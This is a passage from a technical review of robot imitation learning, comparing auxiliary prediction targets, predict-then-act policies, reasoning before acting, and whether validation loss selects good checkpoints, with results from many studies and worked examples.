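The methods in the last two rows also train features to reflect which states tend to follow which, but in different ways. Predicting one step ahead helped little, while predicting further ahead helped substantially when the input was the measured state. Regularisation alone wouldn't explain why predicting further ahead helps more.

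With images, the gain was only three points, and it came mostly from the manipulation environment, where success rose from 12% to 17%. In the two image-based mazes, success rose from 67% to 68% and from 24% to 26%. Lawson and colleagues tried four values of α for each method in each environment and reported the best result. Plain BC has no α to tune, so this selection slightly favours the auxiliary methods.

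Predicting future video has produced a larger effect in at least one task, packing soft parts. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) compared two versions of a policy built on the same pretrained video network. The version that kept predicting video while learning to act succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, while the version without video prediction succeeded in 13 of 20. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for other tasks.

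*Cosmos Policy* (2026), another policy built on a video model, also predicts the future state and its value. Removing these predictions reduced average success on LIBERO from 98.5% to 97.0%, and on its longest tasks from 97.6% to 94.0%. However, LIBERO hardly tests generalisation.

### Comparing images, masks, motion and grasp points

Luo, in *An Empirical Study on Auxiliary Task Joint-Training for Diffusion Policy*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, compared four targets using the same type of policy. The encoder compressed each image into 256 numbers, and an auxiliary head used them to predict one of the following:

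- **The image itself.** This target is free.
- **A mask of the relevant objects**, marking the object that the robot is handling and its destination. The simulator provides masks automatically. For real images, Luo used a pretrained segmentation model and a tool that lets a person check and correct its masks.
- **Optical flow**, meaning how far each pixel moves between two images. A pretrained network can compute this without human labels.
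- **Keypoints**, the positions where the gripper grasps and releases the object. These come from the gripper's recorded movements and a calibrated camera.

The simulated tasks were fitting a square nut onto a peg, with and without shadows, and picking up a can. Only the objects' starting positions and orientations varied. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the three settings.

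| Extra target | 50 demonstrations | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 90.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 |
| Image | 79.1 | 93.4 | 96.7 | 95.5 |
| Object mask | 78.4 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Optical flow | 79.9 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| Keypoints | 64.4 | 80.9 | 91.4 | 89.7 |

No target helped noticeably with 50 demonstrations. Images and masks helped by about three points with 100 demonstrations and not at all with 200. If the main benefit were more information per image, the gain should have been largest with 50 demonstrations. Each figure averages only two training runs, so differences of this size are uncertain.

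Luo argues that masks make the encoder ignore shadows, while reconstructing the image makes it represent them. The simulation results don't clearly support this. In the nut task with shadows and 100 demonstrations, the success rate rose from 80.8% to 88.0% with image reconstruction and to 86.8% with masks. Masks did better only with 200 demonstrations, at 98.0% compared with 94.2% for image reconstruction.

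The masks' benefit in this setting also depended on the weight. With 100 demonstrations, masks reduced success to 75.8% at a weight of 0.2 and produced the 86.8% only at 0.5. Image reconstruction did worse at the higher weight, with success falling from 88.0% to 84.0%. A comparison at a single weight could therefore have favoured either target.

Keypoints are the closest of these targets to a goal's coordinates, and they did worst. The auxiliary head predicted wrong positions in new scenes, and the robot's most common failure was to grasp in the wrong place. Luo suggests that keypoints may require a stronger encoder or three-dimensional input. The loss weight is another possible cause, because the target coordinates were in pixels. If they weren't rescaled, the keypoint loss could have been much larger than the action loss even at a weight of 0.2. Raising the weight to 0.5 lowered success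 in the nut task without shadows from 88.6% to 80.4% with 100 demonstrations. Luo didn't try a weight below 0.2, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from predicting grasp points.

Luo also tested a real robot arm that had to put a cucumber on a plate and then a tomato in a bowl. With 30 demonstrations, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without an extra prediction target, 16 with masks and 9 with image reconstruction. With 20 demonstrations, the figures were 11, 13 and 8. Masks added only two successes each time, too few to be convincing. They did eliminate cases where the arm missed its target, but there were only two of these per condition.

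*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) found a similar ranking in a different kind of robot model. Predicting masks raised success by 0.8 points with few demonstrations and 1.5 points with the full data, while predicting optical flow lowered it by 1.3 and 0.7 points respectively. These effects are small, but they agree with Luo's, which makes it more plausible that identifying the relevant objects helps more than tracking every moving pixel.

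### Supervising what decides success

*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, October 2026) examines which positions are worth predicting. It studies planning rather than BC, using a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. The planner receives a picture of the desired outcome, tries many action sequences in the model, and chooses the one whose predicted features are closest to the picture's.

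The model's features must distinguish success from failure. In a cube-stacking task, the robot's hand had to finish within 2 cm of its goal and the object within 4 cm, but a linear readout of the hand's position from the features had a median error of about 3 cm. Hara and Suzuki therefore added a loss for predicting the positions of the hand and objects, and discarded the extra prediction heads after training. Training the features to predict the hand's position reduced the error to 0.14 cm.

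The models were compared on the same 2,000 trials. In some trials, the object was already in place and the robot only had to move its hand to the hand's goal. In the others, it also had to move the object. The table shows the results for stacking, with changes in percentage points.

| Extra prediction | All trials | Object already in place | Object must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 30.1% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
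| Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Objects | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Hand and objects | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Predicting only the hand or only the objects appears not to help overall, because gains in one kind of trial cancel losses in the other. Across four manipulation tasks, the best choice of quantities raised success by between 3.4 and 5.1 points. Predicting a quantity that didn't affect success, such as the hand's position when only the block's position mattered, made no significant difference. These results fit the idea that an extra prediction helps by adding task-relevant features. An exception was inserting a coffee pod, where predicting the pod's position raised success by 3.9 points but predicting both the pod and the hand didn't help.

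The weight also mattered in the stacking task, where predicting the hand raised success by 5.25 points with a weight of 0.03 but lowered it by 1.30 with a weight of 1. The targets were standardised, so their units can't explain the difference. The researchers compared these weights on the evaluation trials, which makes the better result somewhat optimistic. They also trained only one model for most conditions. Five stacking models that predicted both quantities, with different weights and random seeds, improved by 1.35 to 11.35 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

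Better features didn't always lead to better performance. The model trained to predict the objects also gave a more accurate readout of the hand's position than the baseline, but it did worse when only the hand had to move. With the frozen encoder V-JEPA 2, the extra loss cut the error in the hand's position from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Hara and Suzuki could not explain this.

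It is unclear how far these results apply to BC. The planner compares whole feature vectors, so any change in the features can change its choice. A cloned policy's action head can learn to ignore some of the features. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) also points out that a loss on the state penalises errors in all coordinates equally, while a loss on the action, which BC uses, emphasises the errors that would change what the expert does.

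On a real robot, the hand's position can usually be calculated from the joint angles, so recording it takes almost no extra work. Object positions, such as those in the sweeping task, are harder to get, but developers need them only for the training data.

### Predicting where the expert looks

A human expert's gaze can show which part of the image matters without anyone labelling it. In *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) recorded a person flying a simulated drone through a forest to find a truck. Their policy had one head that predicted the joystick commands and another that predicted where on the screen the person was looking, with equal weights on the two losses.

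They trained on 180 demonstrations and tested on 20 new pairs of starting point and truck location. Over six training runs, predicting gaze raised the completion rate from 16.8% to 30.5%. The collision rate barely changed, at 52.5% without gaze and 50.8% with it. All the flights took place in one forest with 25 possible locations, so the test mostly required new combinations of familiar places.

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Algorithms with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used gaze in Atari games without adding a prediction head. The loss penalises the encoder for low feature activity where the player looked, but not for activity elsewhere. It improved BC in all 13 comparisons, six with expert players and seven with novices. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the score rose from 1,259 to 1,805, although the human players scored over 27,000.

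They also replaced the gaze maps with maps of motion in the image, using a variant of BC that infers the demonstrator's actions from the images. Gaze did better than motion in five of six games, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 470 against 70 in Ms. Pac-Man. Both versions constrained the encoder in the same way, so this is further evidence that the content of the target matters.

Recording gaze requires an eye tracker and a human expert. Bera and colleagues argue that recording gaze adds almost no cost when someone is already operating a robot through a screen. The Atari recordings were less convenient because the game paused at every frame until the player acted. Gaze is also an imperfect guide. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses gaze to reduce causal confusion, notes that misleading objects can distract human experts too, and that the encoder needs to represent more than the point of gaze to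 choose an action.

### Object and goal positions in larger robot models

Several recent robot models predict positions as an auxiliary objective. *SG-VLA* (2026) reports that predicting object masks and positions helped a mobile robot in every manipulation scenario it tested. Simply training all the auxiliary tasks together with the policy failed, but with a progressive training schedule, average success reached 73%, an improvement of 22% over the best version without auxiliary tasks.

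*ROCKET-2* (2025) trains a Minecraft agent to find a target that a person has marked in an image taken from a different viewpoint. It reports average success of 65% over three tasks with BC alone. Predicting whether the target was visible added six points, and a loss for matching the target between the two views brought success to 94%. This is one of the largest gains from an auxiliary objective in a cloned policy, and it suggests that BC alone had not learned to connect the goal with what the agent saw.

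The exact definition of the target can matter as much as its type. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision* (2026) trained a policy to predict the current stage of the task and the robot's joint positions at the next transition between stages. Average success over four tasks was 58.5%, compared with 53.3% without the joint positions. Predicting the joint positions a fixed 50 steps ahead instead reduced success to 50.0%, which was worse than not predicting them at all.

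Models that start from a pretrained network may benefit for another reason. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) mixed robot demonstrations with other kinds of data and tested the resulting models on LIBERO-Plus. Training on image captions helped more than training on questions about where objects are, and even text without images helped. The proposed explanation is that the extra data keep the network from losing what it learned in pretraining. If that is right, some gains in these models have little to do with locating the goal and may not carry over to a small policy trained from scratch.

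An auxiliary prediction can also overfit. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes a robot that works with a person and learns to predict the pose of the person's hand, which gave modest but consistent gains. But the hand-prediction error rose when the researchers tested the model on data from a different person. The extra objective had not taught the network to recognise hands in general, so it could do little to help when the collaborator changed.

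## Does it matter whether the action is computed from the predicted goal?

In auxiliary BC, the action can still depend on something in the image other than the goal. A predict-then-act policy should prevent this by computing the action from the predicted goal, but whether it does depends on what else reaches the action head and how good the prediction is.

### Four goal positions

A goal lies on a line at position p, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. The expert's action is the sign of p, with −1 for left and 1 for right. The policy also receives a number b for the background colour. In every demonstration b equals the sign of p, perhaps because someone recorded the left-hand goals in one room and the right-hand goals in another. In the test the rooms have swapped colours, so b always has the opposite sign to p.

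All the policies below are linear and train with squared error, and the encoder passes on both p and b.

BC outputs w₁p + w₂b. To match the expert at positions 1 and 3, the weights must satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The only solution is (0, 1), so the policy copies the background, ignores the goal and moves the wrong way every time in the test. In the earlier two-input example, many weights fitted the demonstrations, and the scale of the inputs determined which were learned. Here the loss is lowest when the policy uses only the background, because b stays the same across goals that need the same action, while p varies.

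Auxiliary BC adds a second head that predicts p as u₁p + u₂b. Its equations are u₁ + u₂ = 1 and 3u₁ + u₂ = 3, so it learns the weights (1, 0). The action head still learns the weights (0, 1), because the encoder passes on both p and b. In the test, the network therefore predicts the goal's position exactly but sends the robot in the opposite direction.

A predict-then-act policy uses the same predicted position, p̂, but computes the action from it alone, as w·p̂. The best weight is

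w = (mean of p · sign(p)) / (mean of p²) = 2/5 = 0.4.

| Goal position p | Right action | Background b in the test | Output of BC and auxiliary BC | Output of predict-then-act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |

If the robot follows the sign of the output, the predict-then-act policy is right at all four positions. Yet its mean squared error on demonstrations, including held-out ones, is 0.2, while BC's is 0. In the test, its error is still 0.2, while BC's is 4. Choosing by validation loss would therefore select BC, which always fails in the test. A non-linear action head could learn the sign function exactly, but the two policies would then have the same validation loss, which would give no basis for choosing between them.

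### How the shortcut comes back

The predict-then-act policy succeeds because b cannot affect its action. If the action head receives b as well as p̂, its training equations are the same as BC's, and it again puts all its weight on b. Several of the policies described below do pass the current observation to the action head together with the prediction. The two descriptions of procedure cloning's sweeping policy disagree on whether its action head receives the observation.

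The example also depends on b revealing the goal's direction but not its distance, so that b alone can't predict p. Suppose instead that the background has four shades, with b = p in training and b = −p in the test. As in the earlier two-input example, the demonstrations then don't separate the goal from the background, and gradient descent starting from zero gives

p̂ = 0.5p + 0.5b,

which is 0 for every goal in the test. The predict-then-act policy therefore outputs 0 everywhere. So do BC and auxiliary BC, whose action heads learn 0.2p + 0.2b.

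### Errors in the prediction

As in procedure cloning, errors in the prediction carry over to the action. If p̂ is too low by 1.5, the robot still moves the correct way when the goal is at 3, but wrongly moves left when the goal is at 1. A policy that relied on the background would have chosen correctly in both cases, as long as the rooms kept their colours. A predict-then-act policy with a poor estimate can therefore do worse than BC in familiar scenes.

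These errors are easy to miss when the action head trains only on the expert's true intermediate values. Hu and Clune (2023) ran into this problem in *Thought Cloning* with an agent that followed written instructions in a simulated grid of nine rooms. At each step, the agent generated a short text such as "open red door to explore", then chose its action from that text, its instructions and its observations. The demonstrations came from a hand-coded solver, and Hu and Clune translated its internal states into texts for a million episodes.

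At first Hu and Clune trained the action network only on the solver's texts. The agent did well in training but often failed in tests. In one test it settled on a wrong plan at step 53 and stuck to it until time ran out at step 2,880. It had never practised recovering from a bad plan. When they switched abruptly to the agent's own texts partway through training, the agent began producing nonsense such as "pickup door door". Gradually replacing the solver's texts with the agent's own worked much better.

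The final agent succeeded in 96.2% of new environments, compared with 91.2% for BC. A BC network about the same size as the agent's, trained on twice as many demonstrations, reached 92.7%. Without the loss on the texts, the agent's own architecture reached only 65.5%, so adding a stage before the action did not help by itself. The agent's lead over BC grew as the tasks became longer or more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune gave the agent the solver's texts in these harder tests, it succeeded almost every time, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong plan rather than carrying it out badly.

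Hu and Clune didn't test an agent that predicts the texts without using them to choose its actions, so the improvement may come from the extra labels, whether or not the action is computed from the predicted text. Their agent also observed symbolic grids instead of images, so background details could not mislead it as they do a camera-based policy.

Even a good prediction can become outdated. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that pushes objects aside to reach a target while its own arm blocks the camera. Before the robot moves, an expert policy with full information plans the movements in a simulated copy of the scene. In the tests, the researchers then shifted every object by up to 15 millimetres in each direction and rotated it by up to 10 degrees, so the plan no longer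 quite matched the scene. Replaying the planned movements succeeded in 43.4% of 511 scenes, while a policy that received both the plan and whatever the camera could still see succeeded in 90.7%.

In that task, the robot can recover from a bad prediction because the action also depends directly on the current observation. Removing that direct input would keep out misleading backgrounds, but the policy would then have no way to correct the error. The states used in training also mattered. With the same number of expert labels, the policy succeeded 87.8% of the time when trained on states from its own attempts and 66.7% when trained on the expert's states. The plan also determined when the robot should stop, so the team did not test the policy without it, and these results don't show how much the plan contributed.

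### Feeding the estimate to the expert

*Estimate, Don't Imitate* reports the largest advantages for acting on a predicted state. Its experts are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on simulated manipulation tasks, with access to exact object positions. The researchers kept the expert unchanged and trained only an estimator, which uses recent camera images, the robot's joint measurements and the goal to estimate the object positions and velocities that the expert needs. The usual approach would be to train a new policy to copy the expert from images.

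The expert recorded 10,000 episodes for each task. BC trained only on the successful ones, while the estimator trained on all of them, since a failed episode still contains correct object positions. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Best BC from images | BC from the true state | Estimator, state loss only | Estimator, mixed loss | Expert with the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
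| Bring a sphere to a goal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Push a cube | 6.1 | 45.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Roll two spheres on a tray with a spiral wall | 36.4 | 23.6 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 96.8 |
| Roll two spheres on an open tray | 11.5 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Turn a cube in a robot hand | 0.7 | 0.4 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 82.6 |

These results are weaker evidence for predicting the state first than they initially appear. BC from the true state receives exact object positions and no images, so no background can mislead it, yet it still fails almost completely on the last two tasks. Most of the estimator's advantage on those tasks must therefore come from keeping a controller that already works. A policy that has to learn both stages from demonstrations, as procedure cloning does, would not have this advantage.

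Training time explains some of the gap as well. Every learned policy in the table trained for 40,000 steps. After 120,000 steps, BC from the true state reached 93.3%, 86.8%, 83.2% and 36.5% on the first four tasks, but only 1.2% on the last. The researchers don't report results for BC from images after 120,000 steps. The simulated tests used the same rendering as the demonstrations, so they don't measure robustness to new backgrounds.

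#### Which errors matter

The mixed loss combines the state loss with a loss on the expert's action, which, as mentioned earlier, emphasises the errors that would change what the expert does. Let e be the error in the estimated state, and let J be the matrix that describes how strongly each part of the expert's action responds to each part of the state. For small errors, the action changes by about Je, so the loss on the action is approximately

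‖Je‖².

If moving an object one centimetre sideways changes the expert's action by 1 unit, and raising it one centimetre changes the action by 0.1, then a sideways error produces 100 times as much squared error in the action as a vertical error of the same size.

Training starts with the state loss alone and steadily shifts the weight to the action loss. This raised success on the open tray from 28.9% to 64.1%, but slightly lowered it in the hand task. Using the action loss from the start usually failed. On the sphere task, one of three runs reached 94.6% and the others 1.9% and 5.9%, and no run succeeded on any other task. In the failed sphere runs, the estimated position of the sphere relative to its goal was wrong by metres. Switching abruptly to the action loss halfway through training reduced success on both trays to 1% or less.

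The intermediate value therefore needed its own labels, at least early in training. The successful action-only run had a median position error of 0.83 centimetres, compared with 1.37 for the estimator that used only the state loss, which suggests that the action loss is a good objective in itself. The difficulty is in reaching a good solution from a random starting point.

#### What the state leaves out

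The tray tasks show the risk of using an intermediate value that contains too little information. The state contains the positions of the two spheres and their goals but not the shape of the tray. BC from images outperformed BC from the true state on both trays, and the researchers suggest this is because the images show the shape at every step. The frozen expert had already learned the shape during training, so it needed only the positions. Slow learning probably explains a good part of the difference, since BC from the true state improved a lot with longer training.

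The researchers also tried cube pushing on a real arm, using an estimator trained only on simulated images with random backgrounds, textures and lighting. The robot reached 19 of 25 goals (76%), compared with 99.2% in simulation. It had trouble mainly because the real cube moved differently from the simulated one. This shows that predicting the state can still work after a large change in appearance. It doesn't show that BC would have done worse, because no BC policy was tested on the same robot.

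### Predicting the next state

Every recording also shows what happened next, which can serve as an intermediate value without extra labels. A *predictive inverse dynamics* policy first predicts a future state and then infers the action that leads there. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses why this might work better than BC.

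Let s be the current state, s′ a later one and a the expert's action. Knowing s′ as well as s lowers the smallest achievable squared error in predicting a by

Δ = mean over s of Var(E[a | s, s′]),

where the variance is over the futures that could follow s. Suppose players pass a pillar on the left half of the time (a = −1) and on the right otherwise (a = 1). From s alone the best prediction is 0, with an error of 1. If s′ shows the player to the left of the pillar, the action must have been −1 and the error is 0. Here Δ is 1.

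When the policy is used, it has to predict s′, and a wrong prediction adds error. With enough data, and ignoring some smaller terms, the method should need no more demonstrations than BC if the squared bias from the prediction is at most Δ. *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?*, the conference version, also counts extra variance from the prediction against the method.

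The method was tested on four navigation tasks with human demonstrations, using positions instead of images. The predictor was a simple lookup that found the closest recorded state and returned the state that followed it in the same demonstration. BC needed three times as many demonstrations on average, and up to five times as many, to reach the same performance. At their best, both methods reached at least 95% of the goals on every task, so the predictive policy's main advantage was that it needed fewer demonstrations.

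The second stage of the navigation policies receives both the current state and the predicted one, so it can compute the action without using the prediction. Changing the predicted state changed the action near the goals, where the players' actions varied, but the action stayed nearly the same where the players were consistent, whatever predicted state the researchers supplied. The four-position policy whose action head receives b behaves the same way, because in both cases another input already accounts for the expert's action.

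Δ can't fully explain the advantage over BC, however. When the demonstrations came from a deterministic planner, the state determined the action, so Δ was zero, yet the advantage grew. Schäfer and colleagues attribute this to more accurate state predictions, but accurate predictions only prevent a loss in performance. The benefit must have another source, which may be that the second stage is easier to learn from few demonstrations than a complete policy.

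Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*. Working out which action connects two states is often simpler than deciding what to do, and the answer usually varies less. They also show that BC and the predictive policy recover the expert exactly with unlimited data and large enough networks. Any advantage must therefore come from learning with limited data, as with the formulas for procedure cloning.

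Morin and colleagues mainly study how to combine a few demonstrations with a large amount of video that has no recorded actions. One method trains a model on the video to predict the next frame, then computes actions from its predictions. Another uses the inverse dynamics model to label the video with actions, then trains an ordinary BC policy on the result. They show that both methods arrive at the same policy when the video is unlimited and the networks are large enough. The BC policy predicts nothing before it acts, so in this limit there is no added benefit from computing the action from a prediction when the policy is used. The benefit comes from the extra video and the easier learning problem.

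Schäfer and colleagues also tried a task with images, a 36-second course through a modern video game. The predictive policy reached 87% of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while BC needed 25 to reach 81%. But the predictor used elapsed time to choose a frame from one fixed demonstration and returned that frame as its prediction. BC had neither a clock nor a reference recording, which may explain part of the difference. Both policies also trained and ran on the same course, so the result shows faster learning but not better generalisation to new scenes.

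### Training with predictions, acting without them

A policy might need to predict the goal each time it acts, or it might be enough to have learned from that prediction in training. Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before each action, including a plan, the next movement and the locations of relevant objects. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of training on this written reasoning from the effect of generating it in use.

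The simulated tests used 90 LIBERO tasks, with the usual starting positions, with more varied positions, and with varied positions plus distracting objects. Each simulated result is an average over 13,500 attempts. The real-robot results come from 444 attempts across four policies. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Training on reasoning | Reasoning in use | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
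| None | No | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Mixed in as separate examples | No | 69.3 | – |
| Before training on actions | No | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Written before the action, but sometimes left out | No | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Written before the action | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |

Mixing in separate examples is a form of auxiliary BC, and it helped by less than two points. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the network learns reasoning and action with largely separate parameters, so the action never depends on the better features, but they didn't examine the networks' internals to check this. The auxiliary head in the four-position example failed for the same reason.

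Placing the reasoning before the action in training raised success in simulation by nine points, and the gain remained when the model skipped the reasoning at test time. The order therefore mattered mainly during training. When the model was shown correct reasoning but not trained to produce any, it succeeded only 70.3% of the time. More computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding meaningless tokens, which give the network extra computation but no information, lowered success to about 64%.

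On the real robot, the policy that reasoned while acting scored 17 points higher than the one that had learned to act without reasoning. The standard errors were between 4 and 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy without reasoning more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target location was unusually high, it succeeded in 25.0% of attempts, compared with 58.3% with reasoning. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the LIBERO texts vary so little within each task that the model can absorb them during training, whereas the real-robot tasks are more diverse. However, reasoning while acting cuts the number of decisions per second to about a third.

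The same disagreement has arisen over world action models, which predict future video as well as actions. *Fast-WAM* (2026) keeps the video loss in training but does not predict video at test time, and its controlled comparisons suggest that most of the benefit comes from better features learned in training. *GlanceWAM* (2026) instead emphasises the benefit of predicting future images at test time, which improved performance by 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks within a single architecture.

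The type of test may explain part of the conflict. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) points out that the evidence for skipping the prediction comes from tests that resemble the training data. It cites another model, Faster-WAM, for which making the prediction during use mattered when the environment changed. But similarity to the training scenes can't explain everything, because in the simulated reasoning experiments, the policy that skipped its reasoning did about as well even with moved objects and distractors, scoring 69.1% compared with 68.2% with reasoning.

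As a compromise, *iWAM* (2026) runs its video model once and passes the model's internal activations to the action policy, without generating any video. These activations correspond to the demonstration's future during training but to a future the model samples itself in use, so the action policy may still face predictions worse than any it learned from.

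## When should training stop?

In most supervised learning, developers stop training when the validation loss is lowest. After that point, the training loss usually keeps falling while the validation loss rises, because the network has begun to fit chance details of the training examples.

This rule assumes that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss will perform best in use. That is reasonable for a network that labels photographs, because the held-out photographs resemble the ones it will label later and most mistakes are about equally serious. Some roboticists follow the rule too, including the developers of ACT, a policy for two-armed robots, according to Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024).

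### Why the lowest loss can pick the wrong checkpoint

The validation loss covers only the expert's states, so it can't show how well a checkpoint recovers from its own mistakes. It also gives every moment the same weight. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, give the example of a gripper that moves a bottle. The grasp has to be precise, but the route through the air afterwards can vary a lot without any harm. Suppose that a demonstration has 200 frames, 20 of which show the grasp, and that two checkpoints have these squared errors:

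| Checkpoint | Error while moving | Error while grasping | Mean over all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.027 |

The rule selects B, although B is three times as far off (0.3 against 0.1) when the gripper closes around the bottle.

With diffusion policies and their close relatives, flow policies, the loss doesn't even measure the error of the action that the robot carries out. To train a flow policy, developers mix the expert's action a with random noise ε,

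x = (1 − t)ε + ta,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives x and the observation and predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in several small steps.

Suppose the expert in the sweeping task delivers its load to the left bowl (a = −1) or the right bowl (a = 1) equally often in the same situation. At t = 0 the network's input contains no information about a, so the best prediction is the average action minus the noise, 0 − ε, with a mean squared error of 1. An overfitted network might always predict 1 − ε, the value for the right bowl. Its squared error is 0 when the held-out demonstration goes right and 4 when it goes left, which averages to 2. The validation loss at this noise level has doubled even though the robot still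 delivers its load to one of the bowls.

The finished actions of both networks have the same mean squared error, 2. The first network goes left or right at random and the second always goes right, but each disagrees with the expert half the time.

### Early evidence from games and robots

In the 2019 MineRL competition, entrants trained agents to gather resources and craft tools in the video game Minecraft. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an agent that learned from recordings of human players. It chose its actions based on a 64 by 64 pixel image and a list of the player's items, and came fifth out of 40.

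The researchers later trained the network six more times and tested it at intervals, averaging the score over 200 games at each test. After two million updates, the score rose and fell without improving consistently. Stopping at the right moment raised it from 9.5 to 13.1, or 38%. Luck probably accounts for part of that gain, because the researchers picked it out of many tests, and most differences between neighbouring tests were within the range of chance.

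Their main suggested cause is uneven training batches. The competition's software supplied consecutive frames from the same games, so some batches were unrepresentative. Drawing batches from a pool of 500,000 frames instead of 10,000 cut the variation in the training loss to a quarter. But all six runs already used the larger pool, so uneven batches can't be the whole explanation.

Rare actions probably contributed too. Players craft something in only about one frame in a thousand, but an agent can't progress without crafting tools. When Kanervisto and colleagues programmed the crafting steps by hand, the scores of three agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. A checkpoint's score can therefore depend heavily on actions that barely affect its average loss.

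*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether validation loss finds the better checkpoints, which the Minecraft experiments didn't do. The tasks included lifting a cube and fitting a nut onto a rod. The policies learned from 200 or 300 human demonstrations per task and received either exact object positions or camera images. In simulation, the researchers evaluated checkpoints throughout training, using 50 rollouts for each.

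Using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss lowered the success rate by 10% to 100% relative to the best checkpoint (at 100%, the chosen policy never succeeded). Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, because the best score among several dozen checkpoints is partly luck. Using the final checkpoint lowered the success rate by amounts in the same range, so training for longer isn't a reliable rule either, although Park and Levine cite this study as evidence that overfitting can help.

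Hugging Face found a similar pattern with a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 500 test episodes for each checkpoint.

| Training steps | Validation loss | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.041 | 40.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.097 | 62.8% |
| 90,000 | 0.056 | 50.9% |

Of these three checkpoints, the one with the highest validation loss also had the highest success rate. With ACT, on a task where one robot arm hands a cube to the other, the loss barely reflected the improvement in success. It fell by 2% between 30,000 and 100,000 steps, while the success rate rose from 53.3% to 62.2%.

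### A diffusion policy at its lowest validation loss

He and colleagues, who ran the cup experiments, also trained a diffusion policy with a third of the data held out for validation. The validation loss was lowest near step 650, which is when training would ordinarily stop. At that point, the mean squared error of the policy's actions on its own training examples was still about 1,800 and had not levelled off. They conclude that a diffusion policy has to overfit before it can produce accurate movements.

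The test shows only that the policy could not yet reproduce its demonstrations at step 650. The paper reports no rollouts from that checkpoint, at either familiar or new cup positions, so it doesn't show how early stopping affects generalisation.

The data split may also have caused the early minimum in validation loss. The cup dataset had one demonstration per position, so if the researchers held out whole demonstrations, every validation cup position was missing from training. A policy that replays stored movements would get these positions wrong, so its validation loss would rise as it memorised, even while it got better at the training positions.

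### Success that rises with validation loss

The mismatch might simply come from having so few demonstrations. Park and Levine tested this with far larger datasets on OCBench, the simulated benchmark from their feature-scaling experiments. They trained flow policies on two tasks, using 30,000 demonstrations of moving two blocks to fixed positions and 10,000 of putting blocks in a drawer and opening a window, then locking both the drawer and the window.

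On both tasks, the validation loss reached a minimum and then kept rising. Success generally didn't fall as the loss rose, and the final policy did substantially better than the one with the lowest validation loss.

They then varied the amount of data, comparing 10,000 demonstrations with 50,000 for a task with a single block, and 10,000 with 30,000 for the drawer and window. In both cases the policy trained on more data succeeded slightly less often. The difference was statistically significant, and the curves average over four independently drawn datasets of each size.

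Park and Levine cite earlier reports of this reversal in robotics and in a driving study, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). Those researchers suspected that the larger datasets were biased or differed from the smaller ones in other ways. That can't be the reason here, because the same scripted expert produced both datasets under the same conditions.

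Park and Levine discuss three possible explanations. One is that the flow loss is a poor measure of performance, as the two-bowl example suggests, so they also measured the squared error of the finished actions on held-out demonstrations. This error tracked success better than the flow loss did, but it levelled off after about 200,000 steps while success kept rising, and it didn't fully account for the disadvantage of larger datasets.

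Another possibility is that the network was too small to make use of the extra data. But networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, still did better when trained on the smaller datasets. This makes a lack of capacity unlikely to be the only cause, although there were only two training runs per setting.

Their third hypothesis is that overfitting reduces distribution shift. A policy that closely follows the nearest stretch of a demonstration stays near states for which it has training data, so its errors are less likely to compound. The policy in the cup experiments behaved roughly this way. Such a policy would still need features that generalise, because it must choose a suitable stretch for a new situation.

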